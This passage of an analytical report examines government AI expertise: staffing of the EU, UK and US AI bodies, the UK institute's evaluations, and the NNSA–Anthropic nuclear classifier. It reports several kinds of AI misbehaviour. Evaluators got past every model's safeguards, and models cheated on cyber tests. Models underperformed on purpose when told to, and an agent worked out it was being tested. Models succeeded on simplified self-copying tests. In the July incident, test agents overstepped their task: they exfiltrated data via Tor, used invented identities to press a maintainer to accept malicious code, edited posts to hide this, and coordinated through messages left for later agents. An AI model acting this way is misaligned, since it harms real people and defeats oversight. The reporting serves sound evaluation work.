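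The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, a 2026 report of a parliamentary reply by the responsible commissioner. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total is a poor measure of the office's frontier expertise because the office also promotes innovation and handles many matters unrelated to frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a better measure, reporting that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them in August 2026 and that the Commission expected to fill about 40 more posts during 2027.

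The AI Office's staff total has hardly changed from the original plan. The Commission intended the office to have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A study by Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Transformer put the office's 2025 budget at €46.5 million, about $55 million.

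These comparisons somewhat support the view that continued public investment matters more than origin. Britain, the United States and the EU all started within about a year of one another, and none inherited a state frontier AI program. The United States has by far the most companies to recruit from, yet Britain, which spent more and hired under looser rules, built the larger institute. Headcount is an imperfect guide to knowledge, though. The staff of an 80-person American institute could in principle know more about training models than the staff of a 250-person British one.

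### Shares, former employers and short tenures

People who learned their skills at AI companies often own part of them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic before he cofounded the British institute, which he now chairs. He sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. He told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that the decision "wasn't a trivial" one. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by mid-2026 the newspaper reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. New investors have diluted the early shares, so Hogarth's stake would have grown by less.

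A rule requiring nominees to an expert standards committee to sell their shares would be easy to write and would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But it would be expensive for the people with the most recent experience, and some would decline to serve. An engineer who cannot yet sell their shares might be unable to comply.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the American center. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Burns was asked to resign four days into the job, after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

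The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), reporting that the Commerce Department had selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had become director. The second difference may be mostly one of wording, since new employees often spend their first days on formalities. Several later reports follow the Post's version, but they may only be repeating it.

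Hogarth could end his conflict of interest by selling shares, but Burns could not change where he had worked. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government that rules out people from any company it is in dispute with may lose a large share of the available experts. It may also discourage others from leaving a secure job for a public post they could lose within a week.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from public science, having directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST at the end of June, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to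 name a permanent successor within weeks, but the center still had none in November. By then, the White House had begun to take more direct control of the center's senior staff.

It is hard to blame any of this on the private origin of AI expertise, since a president can also dismiss the leaders of a regulator in a state-born field, as happened at the NRC in 2025. But the NRC had hundreds of experienced engineers below its commissioners, while a small, three-year-old center has fewer experienced staff to continue its work when its director leaves.

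### Why hired knowledge ages

When a government hires someone from an AI company, part of the expertise it has paid for starts to go out of date. Nuclear and aviation knowledge ages more slowly. An inspector who learned about water-cooled reactors in 1990 can still use most of that knowledge, because many of the same reactors are running. The FAA approved the 737 MAX under an amended version of a certificate that dated from 1967. Some knowledge in these fields does become outdated, as the FAA's engineers found when composite materials arrived.

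Frontier AI changes more quickly. An engineer who left a company at the beginning of 2024 missed the arrival of reasoning models, which developers reward during training for reaching correct answers and which work through a problem at length before replying. OpenAI released its first one that September. Someone used to older models might test a reasoning model without giving it enough time to think, and conclude that it was much less capable than it was. The scale of the work changes too. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and over three years this comes to

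3.3³ ≈ 36

so the largest training run an engineer remembers may soon look small.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. In 2018, a researcher who moved from Google to a government could have kept up fairly well by reading papers. Companies now keep much of what they know about frontier AI secret because they are competing with one another, as the Institute for Progress points out.

Short tours of duty can keep an institute's knowledge closer to current practice. Suppose an institute hires company engineers at a steady rate, each stays for T years, and none of them learns anything new about training methods after leaving the company. At any moment, the average engineer left the company T/2 years ago. That is one year with two-year tours and three years with the EU's maximum of six. But two-year tours also mean that half the staff leave every year, that many of them may be hoping for a job at a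 company they are now testing, and that few stay long enough to remember why a rule was written.

Some kinds of knowledge last much longer. The chemistry of nerve agents and the statistics of experimental design do not change when a company releases a new model. The Institute for Progress expects that the American center's tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems more plausible for the methods and equipment behind the tests than for tests that depend on being difficult, where it seems optimistic. A test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. The institute itself notes that drawing out a model's full ability takes a lot of experimenting with the software around it.

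Newcomers may also become useful sooner in AI than in weapons design, where they needed about five years. Davies was leading a team at 25. If young evaluators can learn the work in a year or two by testing one new model after another, it matters less how long ago their colleagues worked at a company. They would learn to judge models by testing them, but how much they could learn about how companies build models would depend on what the companies let them see.

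Accounts of that access differ. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safeguards with the institute but not their training methods. In that case, the institute's staff can stay current on safeguards, but their knowledge of training becomes more outdated with each release.

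The EU has tried to solve this by law. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from companies and, where necessary, access to their models. Its staff can ask for a description of a training run that no former employee could give them. They still need experts who can tell whether the description omits anything important, and the Commission is offering one-year contracts for that work.

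## The record of government AI testers

When Britain and the United States set up AI testing institutes in 2023, neither government had much experience examining frontier models. The institutes' published work is the best evidence of how much a government can learn about a technology that companies built. The British record is much fuller, partly because the Trump administration told the American institute in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations.

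### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation needs the developer's agreement, because no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary arrangements from 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two institutes deep access to their systems. For some cyber tests, the AI Security Institute switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past them.

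The staff then work out how the model's abilities might lead to harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives the example of an inexperienced attacker. In that case, the test questions should read like a beginner's, and staff might take them from records of real beginners using a model.

For cyberattacks, the task is often a "capture the flag" challenge. Staff hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Marking is easy because the model either returns the right text or does not. Open-ended biology questions take more work to mark. Specialists write a marking guide, a second language model grades the answers, and staff compare its grades with those of human experts.

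Before the scored runs, staff try to bring out the model's full ability by rewording the instructions, giving it tools or training it a little further. They make these adjustments on one set of tasks and score the model on another, to avoid tailoring it to the scored tasks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best software that outsiders had built around models raised average success on a public programming benchmark by almost 40 percent in late 2024.

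A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so for the *Trends Report* staff usually ran each task ten times per model. Ten attempts give a rough idea of ability but can miss something uncommon. Suppose a model fails all ten. The highest success rate, p, that would still produce ten failures 5 percent of the time comes from

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.26

so a model with no successes in the test might still succeed about one time in four.

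Time is short before a release, so the institute tests in stages. In the scheme it described in 2024, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, specialists probe the model by hand for another week or two. A large jump in ability can justify several more weeks of work, including trials that compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search.

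Finally, the staff tell the developer what they found, including any attacks that got past its safeguards. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. In 2024 the institute considered the science too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe based on such tests.

### What two years of testing found

The *Trends Report* compiled results from more than 30 frontier systems. In biology and chemistry, staff wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists, mostly with PhDs, scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's score was about 60 percent higher than the biologists', which would be about 61 percent if the increase is relative rather than in percentage points.

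One experiment came closer than question-answering tests to measuring whether a model could help someone do harm. People without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54 percent of the other group had. The institute also had some AI-written plans checked in a laboratory. But a beginner may still be unable to carry out a sound plan without the tacit knowledge that bomb designers described.

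Models also became better at working alone. In late 2023 the best ones completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. Models' success rate on simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had seen no model try this spontaneously.

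Government testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. In 2026, The New York Times described these weaknesses as major safety gaps in models including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. But some developers had made their safeguards much harder to get around. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

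This seems to support the view that public investment matters more than origin, though the published results seldom make clear which faults the developers already knew about. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Even if the companies already knew about half of them, the rest would be a respectable result for three years' work.

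### A 32-step attack

The institute's cyber results changed fastest. In 2025, models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024, and one model completed a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling at least every eight months. In May 2026, it found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend.

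Short tasks leave out the hardest part of a real attack, which is to do many things in the right order without getting stuck. The institute therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. It has 32 steps across four subnets, or separate sections of the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If a model got each step right 95 percent of the time and could not retry, its chance of finishing would be

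0.95³² ≈ 0.19

With 99 percent reliability, the chance would be about 0.72. Real agents can retry many steps, but the arithmetic shows why a modest improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the following spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. A rule based on the December finding would have needed revision within about five months.

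The results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. When the institute raised the usual limits, models solved harder tasks and the field's rate of progress appeared different. A statement that a model "cannot" complete an attack therefore means little unless the computing budget is given, and a well-funded attacker might use more than the testers did.

### Open models and Kimi K3

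A government can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download its weights. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on short cyber tasks and cyber ranges. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

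Such an estimate is useful to rule-makers. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January, they can expect that anyone may be able to download a similar model by about the summer. But the estimate rests on a few models, and the next release could change it.

The British and American institutes then examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company released the model on July 16 and planned to make its weights available by July 27, according to CAISI (2026). The institutes published preliminary findings between those dates. Evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to the simulated network, and it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

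Kimi K3 did much worse on another set of tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it achieved no full exploits, which are attacks that let an intruder run any command on the target, while the leading American models achieved them on 20 of 41 tasks. The two results can both be right because "The Last Ones" has known weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a model can get through by persistence, whereas developing a full exploit takes more technical skill. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

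This was fast for public bodies. The results reached the public before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, after which nobody could have recalled the model. But neither institute had the power to delay the release, and a few days' warning mainly helps the people who have to defend networks.

### Cheating, and noticing the test

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute also reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating here means getting the right answer by a route the test's designers meant to rule out. For example, a model that is supposed to break into a server might instead find the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete. The score would then overstate the model's hacking ability, though its habit of looking for shortcuts might itself be worth knowing about.

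Evaluators catch cheating by reading transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did. Transcripts can be long, so the institute has built and published software that helps staff find the parts worth reading. Evaluators must use judgment to decide whether an unexpected move was cheating or just clever.

A model might also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. In April 2026 staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the institute's own computers. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute had already shown that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so unprompted.

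### Unsanctioned attacks during the institute's own tests

On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond its task and was trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

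Staff stopped all the related tests within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so nine in 43 should not be read as the chance of such behavior. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

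The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an attentive person had prevented it. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. The behavior had begun on July 25, three days before the alert.

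Some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were a stunt to show off the developers' new models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely, since much of the institute's account concerns its own mistakes.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs evaluations. It was ready to resume most testing about two months later, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

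By the end of September the institute had also built a simulation to measure this kind of behavior. In the simulation, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. Turning a near miss into a working test within two months is a good sign, given that the NRC took a similar warning from Davis-Besse seriously only after a partial meltdown.

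### Testing by permission

The institute can tell a company that its model is dangerous but cannot stop the company from releasing it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants the government to fill these gaps, including with legal powers over access to models.

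The weakness had become obvious that September, when the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer take it for granted. A British law might not have helped much, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. A company facing a British demand and a conflicting request from its own president would probably obey the president.

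The institute also has limited knowledge of how models are trained. An evaluator may find that a new model deceives people more often than the last one but not know what the developer changed. The institute could then run more tests and guess at the cause, or ask the company. It investigated the July incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, but in August it still could not be certain whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

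### The American center stops publishing

The American center once published in much the same way. In late 2024, it worked with the British institute to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It later evaluated Chinese models by itself, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. NIST reported that the model was the most capable Chinese one at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

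In June 2026, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The center was to keep testing models for the government's own use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

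The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out the following month, so the halt was not total. But that assessment found that the Chinese model lagged American ones, so it is little evidence that the center could still publish findings unwelcome to an American company. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

By October the center had its present name, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help run the center. A White House official cited coordination problems.

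In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Critics feared that the government might change or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

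Coordination is a fair reason for settling which agency tests what, but a weaker reason for not publishing results. Growing concern at the time that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons could justify keeping some results secret. However, the British institute handles the same danger by publishing the scores of its riskiest tests and withholding the details. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists transparency and public trust among the British government's reasons for publishing.

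When the center does not publish its tests, an American nominee to an expert standards committee might know from the center's work that a certain safeguard fails but be unable to cite the evidence to colleagues from thirty other countries. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the center's skills are improving. Its thin public record since June is not evidence that its staff have learned less than their British counterparts.

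### Knowing what a model does and knowing why

Britain's AI Security Institute has acquired testing capacity. It can run thousands of attempts, compare the results with human performance and finish within the time a developer allows. Other countries can adopt much of this capacity. Several national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect, and in June 2026 it published an engineering "Playbook" that other organizations can use to build their own version of its system. A government starting from nothing today can copy these tools, but it would still have to learn when to distrust a result.

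The evidence for interactional expertise is good but less direct. The institute's staff have tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, and evaluated a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release to see whether it behaved as its makers intended. Either task would be hard to do without long technical conversations with the companies. Those conversations are private, so an outsider cannot tell how often the institute's staff changed an engineer's mind or accepted a poor explanation.

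The record is thinnest on design knowledge, though the institute has done some research on training. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it studied how an attacker could corrupt a model by planting harmful examples in its training data. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Both studies contribute to understanding how models come to behave as they do, but they are a long way from running the training of a frontier model and deciding what to do when it goes wrong.

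Some of the staff did that work before they joined, so they may know more than the institute's publications reveal. The companies' understanding is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as for an aircraft's or a reactor's, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The institute may therefore be less far behind than a regulator of a mature technology would be, although the companies can at least look up what they did during training.

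### Writing good practice with the companies

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were well placed to help write international standards because they combined technical staff with the standing of a government body. In September 2026, the British prime minister promised to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The following month, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the country's AI Security Institute offered to begin by working with developers and others on good practice that might later feed into formal standards. It said it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

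The institute said a practical reason to act now is that risks have begun to appear while companies are still developing a model. Tests just before release come too late for these risks. But the institute knows least about the earlier stages, so it needs the companies' help more than it did for testing finished products.

OpenAI had published its own first guidelines two weeks earlier. They cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company's proposal was stricter, at least in principle, than what the state body was asking for.

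The British institute proposes to work out the criteria for good practice with the companies. Their engineers can point out rules that would not work, and the institute can add what it has learned from testing several companies' models, which no single developer can see. The FAA also used company engineers, but it set the criteria itself and could refuse a certificate. The institute has no certificate to refuse. If a developer insisted that some precaution during training was unnecessary, the institute could test the finished model for signs of trouble, but it would have to rely largely on the developer's account of how the training had gone.

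## What governments know about weapons and cyberattack that AI companies may not

AI companies depend on governments for knowledge of how nuclear weapons are built, just as governments depend on the companies to learn how AI models are trained. A developer that wants its model to refuse to help build a nuclear weapon needs to know which questions a weapons builder would ask. Few AI engineers know this, and people who learned it in a weapons laboratory may not be allowed to tell them.

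Knowledge of hazards may therefore be the most distinctive expertise a government's nominee can bring to an expert standards committee. A few joint projects between security agencies and AI companies partly test this idea.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its specialists began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

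After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test cases. NNSA staff checked the classifier's labels for these cases, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

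Using invented prompts meant that the NNSA did not have to reveal classified information and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. As Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out, it therefore passed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts as benign. Overall it labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the share of harmful prompts in the test, h, follows from

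0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were thus harmful, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly innocent, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a flagged conversation would be a real threat. The test also had only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 80.

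The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running.

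Anthropic could have built the software and measured its error rate alone, but it could not have been sure that the labels it tested against were correct. Anyone can label the obvious cases, but an innocent-sounding question may matter a great deal to a weapons builder, and an alarming one may concern widely published information. The US government has also long held that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen, so a company that produced accurate labels by itself might break the law.

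The NNSA had the authority to decide which parts of its knowledge Anthropic could use, whereas a retired bomb designer working for Anthropic would have had only the knowledge.

Outsiders cannot check the work, though, because they have not seen the list. The test measured only how well the classifier agreed with the NNSA's specialists, so the score would not have shown anything those specialists had overlooked.

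### A task force, the laboratories and GCHQ

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a broader group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the American AI testing institute. Its other members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government networks, and from the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also took part. The members were to design tests together and run joint exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks.

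The group's membership shows which agencies officials thought understood the hazards. The institute had people who could evaluate models but needed weapons scientists from other agencies. Little of the group's work is public, so its membership is better evidence of the expertise the government could offer than of what the group achieved.

The national laboratories, several of which began in the wartime bomb project, also work directly with AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos agreed to study how scientists could safely use a model in a biology laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three weapons laboratories. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to advise on nuclear uses. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, made Claude available to its staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore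 National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* recommends this arrangement to other laboratories as a blueprint.

Most of this is ordinary scientific work with a new tool that the companies are selling, but it may still spread expertise. A weapons physicist who uses a model every day learns when its answers are reliable and when they are fabricated. A company researcher with a clearance can learn something about weapons, so knowledge of the hazards need not be limited to government employees.

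Britain's AI Security Institute has had links with the intelligence agencies from the start. It grew out of a 2023 task force whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, has since worked with the institute on how outsiders might report ways around AI safeguards, as they already report software flaws. The NCSC drew on its long experience of handling reports of software flaws, and none of its contribution needed to be secret. The institute's own cyber tests, such as the 32-step attack, also come mostly from people who publish their scores.

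Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in national security subjects such as cybersecurity. Anthropic also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration a say in what its product would flag, which is harder than praise to explain as flattery of governments that test and buy its products.

### Thresholds that colleagues must take on trust

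Suppose an American nominee proposes that no developer should release a model that scores above 60 percent on a certain set of weapons questions. A Brazilian colleague asks why the limit is 60 and not 80. The reason may be that models scoring above 60 tend to get one particular step right, and that the step is classified. In that case, the nominee can't explain the limit and can only ask the committee to trust that it is sensible.

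Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so most nominees would be in the Brazilian's position. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives its nuclear-armed members a legal reason to keep quiet, because it forbids them from helping other countries acquire such weapons.

The United States already has a secret threshold of its own. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, printed in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the NSA makes that decision. In a letter to the White House that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) read the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to keep letting the American testing institute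 publish its research where possible. If American researchers may not see the basis for a threshold, a foreign committee member probably won't either.

Other countries have reason to be careful about such requests, because the NSA's record is mixed. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption standard with the agency's advice, and neither would explain some of the design choices, so many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published a new kind of attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. The unexplained choices had made the standard stronger. IBM later revealed that its designers had known about the attack in 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request.

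Trusting the NSA worked out badly for NIST and ISO, which in the 2000s both adopted a random-number generator that the agency promoted. Whoever chose the generator's constants might have been able to predict its output, and documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had planned this. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. When the NSA then offered ISO two new encryption methods, delegates from several allied countries complained that the agency had not properly explained the designs. In 2018 ISO dropped both methods from the standard for which the NSA had proposed them.

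The IAEA has dealt with the same problem in nuclear security, which concerns theft and sabotage more than accidents. It advises each state to assess for itself who might attack a nuclear site, and with what skills and equipment, and then to require operators to defend against that "design basis threat". The method is public, but each state keeps its description of the attackers confidential. Some thresholds are also public. An international treaty on protecting nuclear material puts two kilograms or more of plutonium in the category that needs the strictest protection, but doesn't give the reasoning for that number.

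An AI committee could follow this approach by publishing a method for setting capability limits and leaving each government to fill in the dangerous details. However, the approach suits reactors better than models, because a country that sets its design basis threat too low mainly endangers its own plants and its neighbors, while a model released under a lenient national limit could reach users almost everywhere.

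Between 1996 and 2002, the IAEA, the United States and Russia also worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without learning anything secret about it. The equipment took detailed measurements behind an electronic barrier and showed the inspector only a green or red light. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into use.

A government could similarly run secret questions on a model and report only whether the model passed. Foreign specialists could inspect the testing software beforehand and try it on harmless questions. They could then be fairly confident that the software worked, but they would not know whether the secret questions were any good.

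### Cryptography, where the companies got there first

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, ought to be one of the strongest areas of state expertise. GCHQ mathematicians worked out public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic, several years before university researchers published the idea in the 1970s. The NSA is reputed to employ more mathematicians than any other organization in the United States.

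In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find attacks on two cryptographic methods (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic, 2026). One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On November 30 Anthropic published another attack, this time on lattice cryptography, which is part of the "post-quantum" cryptography meant to withstand future quantum computers. That attack would need an enormous quantum computer that nobody has.

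The private findings were more serious. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had told the government of similar but lesser progress.

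On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency listed methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but he couldn't give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Prince's advice to assume that the problem concerned two of the most common families of encryption.

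Britain was in much the same position as an ordinary committee member. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. He called it new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". Martin (2026) also reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain had kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should change over by the end of 2030.

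People seem to have accepted the warning readily. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and others backed it within about a day. But they were being asked to speed up something they already meant to do. The same companies might want to see the evidence before accepting an unexplained rule that kept a profitable model off the market.

### The reported pause

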